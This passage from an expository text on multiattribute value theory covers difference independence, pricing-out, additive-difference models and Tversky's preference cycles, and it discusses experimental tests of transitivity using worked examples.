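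A sum of logarithms would rank all four lives correctly with the right weights, which depend on the ranges of the attributes. If years run from 1 to 50 (zero has no logarithm) and consumption is fixed, quality needs a weight of about 0.45 and years about 0.55. Smith and Dyer's printed formula mistakenly gives quality twice the weight of years whatever the ranges. With these ranges, it ranks 2 years in full health above 12.5 years at half quality, the same reversal as before.

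When years and consumption are fixed, the person finds equal gains in quality equally valuable. But even with correct weights, the curve for quality in this sum flattens as quality rises, so an analyst might wrongly report that each gain in health matters less than the last.

### When only the order of improvements stays the same

For this person, every improvement in health quality counts for 2 times its size in a 4-year life and 5 times its size in a 25-year life, so a longer life magnifies all improvements without changing their ranking. These judgments satisfy weak difference independence, which requires only that the ranking of improvements in one attribute not depend on the fixed levels of the others.

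To see what form of value follows, take two attributes and set v(0,0) = 0. Write v₁(x₁) for v(x₁,0) and v₂(x₂) for v(0,x₂). At any fixed x₂, the function v ranks improvements in the first attribute just as v₁ does. If the first attribute varies without gaps, the two can differ only in zero and unit, so

v(x₁,x₂) = α(x₂)v₁(x₁) + v₂(x₂).

If the second attribute is also weakly difference independent of the first, then likewise

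v(x₁,x₂) = γ(x₁)v₂(x₂) + v₁(x₁).

Setting the two expressions equal gives

[α(x₂) − 1]/v₂(x₂) = [γ(x₁) − 1]/v₁(x₁)

wherever v₁ and v₂ are not zero. The left side depends only on x₂ and the right side only on x₁, so both equal a constant k. Substituting for α(x₂) gives

v(x₁,x₂) = v₁(x₁) + v₂(x₂) + k·v₁(x₁)v₂(x₂).

If k is zero, v is the sum of v₁ and v₂. Otherwise, 1 + kv is the product of 1 + kv₁ and 1 + kv₂. A high level of one attribute makes improvements in the other more valuable when k is positive and less valuable when k is negative. In the health example with consumption fixed, k is 5 if the reference is one year at quality 0.2.

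For three or more attributes, Dyer and Sarin combine weak difference independence with mutual preferential independence and again obtain either a sum or a product. The earlier proof changes only in that the function φ has to satisfy the weak form of invariance under a common shift. This allows φ to be exponential as well as linear, and an exponential φ turns the sum into a product.

Their theorem was modeled on one about von Neumann–Morgenstern utility, which represents choices among gambles by expected utility. Deichtmann and Sainfort (1997), in *On the Difference Between the Cardinalities of Measurable Value Functions*, pointed out that this kind of function and the kind that represents pair preference are not cardinal in the same way, so the theorem for pair preference needs an additional technical condition, which Deichtmann and Sainfort supplied.

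The two kinds of function can differ when the list of cities is short. Suppose that at a low salary Ann Arbor, Chicago and Boston are worth 0, 30 and 50 points, and that at a high salary Chicago is worth 20 points more than Ann Arbor and Boston 30 points more than Ann Arbor. The order of improvements is the same at both salaries, since the step from Ann Arbor to Chicago is bigger than the step from Chicago to Boston. But multiplying 30 and 50 by the same number can't give 20 and 30, so the derivation above fails at its first step.

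If these numbers were von Neumann–Morgenstern utilities, Chicago would be as good as a gamble with a 60 percent chance of Boston and a 40 percent chance of Ann Arbor at the low salary, but at the high salary the equivalent chance of Boston would be 67 percent. The ranking of gambles over cities would therefore depend on salary. Because probabilities vary continuously even when there are only three cities, the ranking of gambles determines the ratio between the two steps, while the ranking of improvements determines only which is larger.

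### Can prices replace judgments of improvement?

Smith, who was skeptical of strength of preference, asked whether willingness to pay could justify the usual way of building an additive utility. In the doctor's example, job offers differ in salary, location and prestige, which is graded from A to F. The analyst chooses a base location and prestige grade, then asks how much extra salary would make up for moving from each offer's location and prestige to the base. If a job in Los Angeles at 100 thousand is just as good to her as one in Ann Arbor at 120 thousand with the same prestige, then being in Los Angeles rather than Ann Arbor is worth 20 thousand to her.

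In general, this price could depend on everything else about the job. Mutual preferential independence ensures that the price of a location doesn't depend on prestige, but it may still depend on salary. Analysts usually assume that it doesn't, and then they can add up the prices:

v = salary + price of location + price of prestige.

This function can be interpreted through choices between jobs, and Smith concluded that it requires no assumptions about strength of preference. Dyer replied that it already relies on such assumptions. If we measure improvements by these prices, assuming that the price of a location doesn't depend on salary is the same as assuming difference independence. Smith accepted the reply and concluded that both approaches lead to the same result.

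The two assumptions imply each other if prices define the ranking of pairs. If the ranking consists of the doctor's own judgments, neither implies the other. Suppose she values a job by points for location plus 10 times the square root of salary in thousands, and Los Angeles gets 10 points more than Ann Arbor. Location is then difference independent of salary, but the price of Los Angeles varies with salary. A job in Los Angeles at 100 thousand is as good to her as one in Ann Arbor at 121 thousand, so the price is 21 thousand. A job in Los Angeles at 64 thousand is as good as one in Ann Arbor at 81 thousand, so the price is 17 thousand.

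The opposite case is also possible. Another doctor's price for Los Angeles is 20 thousand at every salary, but she judges improvements by differences in the square root of the sum of salary and price. Getting Los Angeles instead of Ann Arbor is worth about 1.42 to her at a salary of 40 thousand and only 0.95 at 100 thousand. Her choices satisfy both of the standard pricing assumptions, but her judgments violate difference independence, which an analyst could not detect from her prices alone.

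Smith and Dyer mention two practical limits. The method makes value proportional to money, which rules out the first doctor's diminishing returns. Some public decisions also have no suitable money attribute, because the experts who judge the other attributes work far from the organization that pays.

### What experiments on adding attributes can test

Psychologists and philosophers began to test additive models long before analysts worried about difference independence. *A Model of Riskless Choice* (Adams and Fagot, 1956), a technical report for the US Office of Naval Research, describes an experiment in which subjects imagined they were employers choosing an executive. Each applicant was rated low, below average, above average or high in intelligence and in ability to handle people, with each level covering a quarter of people in similar jobs. This gave 16 applicants and 120 pairs, and subjects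 said which applicant they preferred in each pair.

Most of these choices reveal little about additivity. In 84 of the 120 pairs, one applicant is at least as good on both traits and better on one, so almost any theory predicts the choice. The informative pairs are the other 36, in which each applicant is better on one trait. Transitivity predicts some of these choices from others, and the additive model predicts more. Write an applicant as (intelligence, ability with people), with levels from 1 to 4, and suppose a subject makes these choices:

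- (1,2) over (2,1)
- (2,3) over (3,2)

If utility is a sum over the two traits, the subject must also choose (1,3) over (3,1), because adding the two inequalities and canceling the common terms gives this result. Transitivity does not imply it, even if we also assume that higher levels are always better.

Adams and Fagot generalized this argument to any number of choices. Their general cancellation law resembles Scott's later condition, with the two traits in place of the two members of a pair. Scott's method shows that the law guarantees an additive utility for every finite set if the subject compares every pair of applicants, though Adams and Fagot believed it was not enough.

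Adams and Fagot compared a subject who breaks the rules to a set of scales that can't detect very small differences in weight. Scattered violations when comparing nearly equal applicants may reflect this kind of inaccuracy or a lapse of attention, while regular violations suggest that the model is wrong. They saw no way to give a strict rule for telling the two apart.

Even a perfect fit would not establish difference independence. An employer might multiply the two levels, because intelligence is of little use in an executive who can't handle people. Raising intelligence from 1 to 4 then adds 3 points if the other trait is at level 1 and 12 points if it is at level 4. Yet this employer passes every test in the experiment, because ranking candidates by the product gives the same order as ranking them by the sum of the logarithms. The experiment tests only whether simple preferences have some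 additive representation. Adams and Fagot stressed that utilities obtained from their model need not agree with those from other methods.

Ratings come closer to a direct test of difference independence, because they show how good people think something is as well as which option they think is better. Birnbaum (1974) describes a 1962 test in which Norman Anderson had 12 subjects rate people described by adjectives. Anderson combined the adjectives systematically and looked for interactions, cases in which the effect of one adjective on the rating depended on the others. If equal differences in ratings stand for equal differences in value, difference independence predicts no interactions. Most subjects' ratings roughly agreed with the additive model.

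The condition about ratings matters because people may use the numbers on a rating scale unevenly. This can create an interaction in the ratings when the underlying impressions add up, or hide an interaction that exists. For example, if an employer values the product of two traits but gives ratings that follow the logarithm of that value, the ratings will show no interaction.

The experimenter could ask more directly, without requesting a numerical rating, whether raising quality of health from 0.5 to 1 is a bigger improvement for someone with 4 years to live or for someone with 25. A person who says "25" has violated difference independence, whatever scale we use to represent the answer.

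### What is at stake in a model with 134 attributes

The Air Force study by Parnell and colleagues had 134 attributes, which shows why analysts want to avoid careful tradeoffs. It compared systems that might give the United States dominance in air and space by 2025. For each attribute, the team first agreed on the general shape of the value curve, such as a straight line or an S, and then assessed points on it. Smith and Dyer point out that agreeing on a shape makes sense only if the curves represent strength of preference. Under mutual preferential independence alone, the same person's curve for quality of health can be straight on one valid scale and bent on another.

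The practice is common. Smith and Dyer found it in studies of watersheds, government vendors and Gulf Coast ports. These studies cited preferential independence to justify an additive value function but didn't mention strength of preference. Popular software for building value functions relies on the same assumptions. Smith and Dyer know of only one application that used the tradeoff procedure to find midpoints, and they suspect that even in that one the subjects ignored the second attribute.

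Sums often work well even when their assumptions fail. Von Winterfeldt and Fischer (1973), in *Multi-Attribute Utility Theory*, report that additive models can approximate other models rather well if more of each attribute is always better, or always worse. In the health example, five levels of quality (0.2, 0.4, 0.6, 0.8 and 1) and five lengths of life (2, 8, 18, 32 and 50 years) make 25 lives and 300 pairs. The faulty sum, which is the equally weighted average of the judged scales, reverses the person's preference in only 14 pairs. In another 12, it ranks one life above another when the person is indifferent.

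But this success is partly due to easy cases. In 200 of the 300 pairs, one life is at least as good on both attributes, so any sensible formula ranks them correctly. All the errors are among the 100 pairs that require a tradeoff, which are the ones people need help with. Choosing between the options that reach a final decision is also likely to require a tradeoff, because analysts can discard an option that is worse than another on every attribute.

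The sum is much worse at valuing improvements. It assigns the same value to an increase in quality from 0.8 to 1 in a 2-year life as in a 50-year life, but the person values that increase five times as much in the longer life. So a faulty sum may be good enough for choosing the best of 43 systems, yet misleading about which upgrade to a system would add the most value.

Von Winterfeldt and Fischer also argue that strict tests of the axioms are impossible in complex decisions, because they require judgments that the decision maker can't make without help. This is persuasive for tests that compare complete alternatives on 134 attributes. Difference independence is easier to check, since the analyst can describe one improvement and ask whether it would matter more if some other attribute were higher. Dyer recommends asking both this question and whether tradeoffs between two attributes depend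 on the rest. If mutual preferential independence holds, the theorem requires only one attribute to satisfy difference independence.

### Complementary attributes and new descriptions

Unlike the linking axiom, difference independence is a condition that a reasonable person can reject. Someone who thinks good health matters more in a longer life isn't confused, and may still think so after careful reflection. The condition describes how certain attributes matter to certain people, so its best defense is that analysts can choose attributes for which it holds. Ralph Keeney developed methods for doing this in 1981 for utilities based on gambles, and Smith and Dyer suggest that analysts could do the same for judged improvements.

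Rescaling an attribute doesn't stop the value of a change in it from depending on the other attributes. If we record the logarithm of quality instead of quality, an improvement from 0.5 to 1 is written with different numbers but is still worth more in a longer life. To remove the dependence, we have to define new attributes that combine the old ones.

Sometimes two attributes combine naturally into one. The job seeker who multiplies weeks of vacation by the travel budget could treat the product as a single attribute, the amount of travel a job allows. Her value is then the sum of a term for location and a term for travel. Smith and Dyer measure the doctor's salary in dollars adjusted for the cost of living, so the same figure buys the same standard of living in every city. This removes one reason a raise might matter more in some cities than in others.

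The music lover with two speakers is a more surprising case, since no rescaling of the first and second speakers could turn his value into a sum. But if we describe each collection by its better speaker and its worse speaker instead, the value is simply

quality of the better speaker + 2 × quality of the worse speaker.

Under the new description, the two attributes can't vary freely, because the worse speaker can never be better than the better one. An analyst can therefore compare improvements only at levels that respect this limit, and the theorems that assume every combination of levels is possible no longer apply directly.

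Redefining attributes can also go too far. If we merge all the attributes into one, difference independence holds trivially because no other attributes remain. The health example comes close to this. If we merge quality and years into quality × √years, the merged attribute is still multiplied by consumption, so the value of improving it still depends on how much the person consumes. Difference independence holds only if we merge consumption too, and the single remaining attribute is then the value of the whole life, which is what the analyst set out to measure.

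## Comparing attribute by attribute, and the cycles that can follow

When value is a sum over attributes, a person can total each alternative separately and choose the higher total. But people often compare alternatives one attribute at a time. A house buyer may decide that one house's better location cancels out the other's better style, and that the only remaining question is whether the larger house is worth the extra money. Tversky (1969), in *Intransitivity of Preferences*, turned this way of choosing into the additive-difference model, in which x ≽ y holds exactly when

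φ₁(u₁(x₁) − u₁(y₁)) + … + φₙ(uₙ(xₙ) − uₙ(yₙ)) ≥ 0.

Each uᵢ is a utility scale for one attribute, and each φᵢ determines how much a difference on that scale counts in the overall comparison. The functions φᵢ are continuous and increasing, and φᵢ(−d) = −φᵢ(d), so an advantage on an attribute counts as much as a disadvantage of the same size.

If every φᵢ multiplies differences by a constant, the terms rearrange into a separate total for each alternative, summed over its attributes. Otherwise, comparing totals and comparing differences can lead to different choices. Tversky expected people to use totals when they see one alternative at a time, as when each political candidate gives a speech on all the issues, and to compare differences when the candidates debate one issue after another.

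### A cycle among three jobs

Suppose someone scores three jobs from 1 to 3 on pay, location and interest:

| Job | Pay | Location | Interest |
|---|---|---|---|
| x | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| y | 2 | 3 | 1 |
| z | 3 | 1 | 2 |

Let φ(d) be √d for gains and −√|d| for losses, on all three attributes. Taking y instead of x gains 1 on pay and 1 on location and loses 2 on interest, which gives 1 + 1 − √2, or about 0.59, so y beats x. Taking z instead of y also gains 1 on two attributes and loses 2 on the third, and so does taking x instead of z. So z beats y and x beats z by the same amount, and the preferences form a cycle.

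The person's preferences are consistent on each attribute taken alone. For example, the person ranks levels of pay consistently, and φ preserves the order of differences in pay because it is increasing. If we read the totals as intensities of preference, difference independence also holds, because the total for a pair of jobs that differ only in pay does not depend on the location and interest they share.

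But no utility function can represent the cycle, because u(y) would have to be greater than u(x), u(x) greater than u(z), and u(z) greater than u(y). No transitive ranking of pairs can satisfy the linking axiom either, because the axiom requires (x,x), (y,x) and (z,x) to rank in the same order as x, y and z, and the preferences among these three jobs form a cycle.

Linear φ removes the cycle. Each total becomes 1 + 1 − 2 = 0, so the three jobs tie. If the attributes have different weights t₁, t₂ and t₃, the three totals are

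t₁ + t₂ − 2t₃, t₁ − 2t₂ + t₃ and −2t₁ + t₂ + t₃.

These add up to zero, so they can't all be positive. If φ instead squares each difference and keeps its sign, each total is 1 + 1 − 4 = −2, and the cycle reverses.

### Why three attributes force linearity

Tversky proved which functions φᵢ are compatible with transitivity, assuming that the additive-difference model holds and that differences on each attribute vary without gaps:

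- With one attribute, preferences are always transitive.
- With two, they are transitive exactly when φ₁(d) = φ₂(td) for some positive t.
- With three or more, they are transitive exactly when every φᵢ is linear.

For two attributes, suppose a gain of *a* on the first exactly offsets a loss of *b* on the second. Making this exchange twice gives three alternatives, each tied with the next. By transitivity, the first alternative ties with the third, so a gain of 2*a* offsets a loss of 2*b*. The same holds for any number of repetitions and for equal fractions of an exchange, and continuity extends it to all amounts. So the offsetting loss is always the same multiple of the gain.

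With three attributes, this result lets us choose units so that all three have the same φ. Now suppose gains of a and b on two attributes offset a loss of c on the third, so that φ(a) + φ(b) = φ(c). Placing two such exchanges end to end gives another one, so c must have the form pa + qb. When b is zero, c must equal a, so p is 1, and q is 1 for the same reason. Hence

φ(a) + φ(b) = φ(a + b),

which is Cauchy's equation again, and φ is linear.

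Without the assumption about gaps, a nonlinear φ need not produce a cycle. If each attribute has only two levels, no cycle is possible whatever φ is, because each attribute has only one size of difference and a linear function can match φ there. Even when the assumption holds, the theorem guarantees only that a nonlinear φ produces a cycle somewhere among all possible alternatives, and the alternatives a person actually faces may not contain one.

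The link between the two rankings can also fail without a cycle. When there are two attributes and the square root is applied to the size of the difference on each, a gain on one outweighs a loss on the other exactly when the gain is larger. Simple preference is therefore transitive, and (1,1) ties with (2,0). But as improvements on (0,0), (1,1) counts for 2 and (2,0) for about 1.41. If these totals measure the person's intensities of preference, they violate the linking axiom.

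### Doubling every loss

Many people feel losses more keenly than gains of the same size, but on a single scale they can still satisfy the axioms for pairs, which concern only how pairs are ranked. As with the doctor's losses, doubling every loss leaves the ranking of signed pairs unchanged, so differences in the original utility still represent it. The felt sizes no longer add, because a gain of 2 followed by a loss of 2 counts as 2 − 4 = −2 although nothing has changed overall.

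A problem arises when one exchange combines gains and losses on different attributes. If losses count double and φ is otherwise linear, taking y instead of x counts for 1 + 1 − 4 = −2, and taking x instead of y counts for 2 − 2 − 2 = −2. Both totals are negative, so there is no cycle, but the person keeps whichever job she started with.

Reversal fails as well. Losing only 1 point of pay also counts for −2, so it ties with taking y instead of x. Undoing both changes breaks the tie, because regaining the pay counts for 1 and going back to x counts for −2. Tversky's model rules this out by requiring φᵢ(−d) = −φᵢ(d).

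### Models without transitivity

Bouyssou and Pirlot (2004), in *‘Additive difference’ models without additivity and subtractivity*, make that requirement optional. They also replace the addition and subtraction in Tversky's model with more general functions, so that x ≽ y holds exactly when

F(φ₁(u₁(x₁), u₁(y₁)), …, φₙ(uₙ(xₙ), uₙ(yₙ))) ≥ 0.

Here φᵢ compares two levels of one attribute and F weighs the comparisons against each other. The resulting preferences can be cyclic or incomplete.

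Bouyssou and Pirlot show that this formula fits any preference, as long as there are enough real numbers to tell the levels of each attribute apart. Further conditions are therefore needed to restrict preferences. For instance, one can require F to increase whenever one of the comparisons becomes more favorable to x, or require φᵢ to change sign when two levels are exchanged. With suitable conditions, each attribute keeps a consistent ranking of its own levels, and cycles arise only when attributes are combined, which is where Bouyssou and Pirlot expect them.

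These models avoid the richness assumptions, such as solvability, that most earlier axiomatizations of Tversky's model needed. But *Following the traces* (Bouyssou and Pirlot, 2013) reports that dropping addition leads to "very weak uniqueness results". So many different functions represent the same preference that the sizes of differences in uᵢ have no meaning, which rules out an interval scale even for a single attribute. The proofs also don't give an analyst a procedure for finding the functions.

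Analysts still use methods of this kind. *Modelling Preferences* (Bouyssou, Marchant and colleagues, 2015) includes among them rules that weigh the criteria in favor of an alternative but allow a very bad result on one criterion to veto it. Counting attributes is enough to produce the cycle among the three jobs, since each job beats another on two of the three attributes. This is Condorcet's voting paradox with attributes in place of voters.

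The attributes can also be states of the world. In regret theory, which Graham Loomes and Robert Sugden proposed in 1982, a person compares two bets by comparing what they pay in each state. If state s has probability pₛ, she chooses x over y when

p₁φ(u(x₁) − u(y₁)) + … + pₙφ(u(xₙ) − u(yₙ)) > 0.

A negative difference is the regret she would feel in that state at having chosen x. Regret theory usually assumes that doubling a regret more than doubles its weight, as happens when φ squares differences. Let x, y and z be bets on three equally likely states, with the jobs' scores as utilities. Then x beats y, y beats z, and z beats x. Expected utility ranks the three bets equal because they offer the same chances of the same prizes. By Tversky's theorem, regret theory with three or more states and a continuous range of prizes is transitive only if φ is linear, which makes it the same as expected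 utility.

### Five gambles and eight students

To find out whether people really have cyclic preferences, Tversky designed gambles on which a simple rule would produce them:

| Gamble | Chance of winning | Prize | Expected value |
|---|---|---|---|
| a | 7/24 | $5.00 | $1.46 |
| b | 8/24 | $4.75 | $1.58 |
| c | 9/24 | $4.50 | $1.69 |
| d | 10/24 | $4.25 | $1.77 |
| e | 11/24 | $4.00 | $1.83 |

The cards showed each prize as a number but the chance of winning only as the black part of a disc, so neighboring chances looked much alike. Someone who ignores small differences in the chance of winning will choose the gamble with the higher prize when comparing neighbors, but the one with the better chance when comparing a and e. This threshold rule is an extreme case of the additive-difference model, with φ flat near zero.

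In a preliminary session, eight of 18 Harvard undergraduates chose in roughly this way. Those eight then chose between each pair of gambles 20 times over five weekly sessions, knowing that they would play one of their choices for money after each session. Tversky counted a student as preferring one gamble to another if the student chose it more than half the time. By this definition, six of the eight had cyclic preferences, and a statistical test rejected transitivity for five. One student chose a over b 75 percent of the time, b over c 85 percent, c over d 80 percent and d over e 85 percent, but chose e over a 85 percent of the time.

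Another student described the threshold rule almost exactly in an interview afterward, but didn't think it would lead to intransitive choices. Among 36 other students, 13 showed the pattern in a single session with these gambles, but only 6 did when the chances were twice as far apart.

In a second experiment, students chose between college applicants with scores for intellectual ability, emotional stability and social facility. Tversky selected 15 of 36 students and adjusted the applicants' scores to the threshold that each student's earlier choices suggested. About 31 percent of the triples of applicants were cyclic. About 20 percent would have been cyclic if the students had transitive preferences with random variation, and about 30 percent if they followed the threshold rule.

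### Cycles or changes of mind?

A person's majority choices can form a cycle even if the person never has a cyclic preference. *Transitivity of Preferences* (Regenwetter, Dana and Davis-Stober, 2011) describes an advisor who meets a student at the alumni center (A), the library (B) or the coffee shop (C), whichever is closest to where she is teaching that day. She teaches in three classrooms, and the order of the places from nearest to farthest is ABC from one, BCA from another and CAB from the third. Over time she prefers A to B on two thirds of days, and the same is true of B over C and C over A, though her order is transitive every day.

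They therefore use a different test. If someone's choices come from a mixture of transitive orders, and she chooses A over B 90 percent of the time and B over C 90 percent of the time, then she must choose A over C at least 80 percent of the time. In general, the frequency of choosing A over B plus the frequency of choosing B over C, minus the frequency of choosing A over C, can't exceed 1. Of Tversky's eight students, only one clearly failed this test, and another was on the borderline. Regenwetter and colleagues also repeated the experiment with 18 unscreened students, and only one failed with updated versions of Tversky's gambles.

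However, a person can pass the test without having transitive preferences. Birnbaum (2021), in *Testing Transitivity of Preference in Individuals*, gives the example of someone who has one cyclic preference a third of the time, the opposite cycle another third, and a transitive order the rest of the time. This person passes because the two cycles cancel out in the choice frequencies. A person with transitive preferences can also fail. Someone who always prefers X to Y, Y to Z, and X to Z will fail if they make mistakes in 30 percent of the choices between X and Z and 10 percent of the other, easier choices.

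Ranyard, Montgomery and colleagues (2024), in *Violations of transitive preference*, reanalyzed Tversky's data together with four replications. Three replications, with 77 participants in total, had not screened for cycles. The best-fitting model implied a majority cycle for 24 of the 77 by one statistical method and for 31 by another. Under the stricter test, which allows for a person changing from one transitive order to another, the numbers fall to 11 and 20. So perhaps a third of people have majority cycles on these gambles, but changes of mind could explain many of them.

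Random mistakes are a much less likely explanation. In four of the studies, Ranyard and colleagues used some of each person's choices to predict whether other choices would form a cycle. Models that imply cycles fitted best for 19 of the 29 people predicted to have one, but for only 4 of the other 31. Most people with cycles seemed to weigh differences in chance against differences in prize, as in the additive-difference model. The threshold model fitted clearly better for only two people.

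Birnbaum separated mistakes from changes of mind by asking the same question twice within a session. In the model, differing answers within a session are mistakes, while preferences can change between sessions. The gambles came from a design in *Predictably intransitive preferences* (Butler and Pogrebna, 2018). For example, X pays £15 with probability 2/3 and otherwise £3, Y always pays £10, and Z pays £27 with probability 1/3 and otherwise £5. If the gambles are independent, X pays more than Y with probability 2/3, Y pays more than Z with probability 2/3, and Z pays more than X with probability 5/9. Anyone who always picks the gamble more likely to pay more will therefore choose X over Y, Y over Z, and Z over X, which is a cycle.

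Twenty-two people answered each question 60 times over 30 sessions. Seven showed significant evidence of cyclic preferences at least part of the time, and 14 changed their preferences between sessions. This is better evidence than a majority cycle because it uses the pattern of answers within each session. But it doesn't confirm the likelier-winner rule. When Birnbaum reanalyzed the original group's choices, about 11 percent of the preference patterns were cycles in the predicted direction and about 18 percent in the opposite direction. In *Identifying Nontransitive Preferences* (2024), Alós-Ferrer, Fehr and Garagnani also separate preferences from noise and find cyclic patterns that noisy transitive preferences can't explain.

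Cycles are less common when the alternatives were not designed to produce them. In *How Do People Evaluate Non-Ideal Budgets?* (2025), 69 of 76 participants chose transitively among budgets with three parts. One of the cycles was a preference for a 25–50–25 split over 42–32–26, 42–32–26 over 25–32–43, and 25–32–43 over 25–50–25. Pooling many people's choices can exaggerate intransitivity. *Is Complexity the Problem?* (2026) finds that, when 31 people's choices among 17 snacks are pooled, some triples, such as fruit snacks, M&M's and KitKat, violate a probabilistic form of transitivity. A separate task shows that these people have very different tastes, so the pooled pattern need not match any one person's preferences.

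Some popular experiments can't detect cycles because they ask people to divide a budget between only two goods. *Does Anxiety Improve Economic Decision-Making?* (2026) points out that, with two goods, choices that never contradict each other directly can't form a longer cycle.

### Is a cycle a mistake?

The classic argument against cyclic preferences is that they make a person exploitable. Someone who has x, but prefers y to x, z to y and x to z, should be willing to pay a little for each exchange and will end up with x again and less money. Tversky accepted that transitivity is compelling but doubted that violating it is always irrational. Comparing attribute by attribute saves effort and usually comes close to a person's true preference. It leads to cycles mainly when someone has arranged the alternatives to exploit it, as Tversky had done.

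This is a good defense of the shortcut, but only as an approximation to a true preference, so it doesn't justify the cycle. In one of Tversky's own examples, a man intends to buy the simplest model of a car for $2,089. The salesman offers power steering, then a radio, then power brakes, and each seems worth its small price. He ends up with a car for $2,593, and may then prefer the simplest one after all, because the extras together aren't worth $504 to him, though he treated each part of that sum as negligible. Adding up the prices would have shown him the conflict. Tversky also cites a 1965 study by Kenneth MacCrimmon in which people who saw their own intransitive choices tended to revise them.

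The three jobs involve the same inconsistency. Going from 1 to 3 on location counts for 1.41 when treated as one difference and for 2 when treated as two separate ones. The earlier defense of concatenation as advice therefore applies here too, and is a reason to revise the preferences and keep the linking axiom.

Regret is harder to dismiss, because the alternative she turned down affects how she feels about the one she chose. Getting y after rejecting x is a different experience from getting y after rejecting z, and caring about that isn't a mistake in reasoning. We could restore transitivity by counting these as different alternatives. But her three choices would then involve six alternatives, with none shared between choices, so transitivity wouldn't rule out any way of choosing. If we keep the bets themselves as the alternatives, we have to give up the link, and with it the single utility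 scale. She can still compare any two bets, but these comparisons don't determine which of the three to choose, because for each one there is another she prefers.
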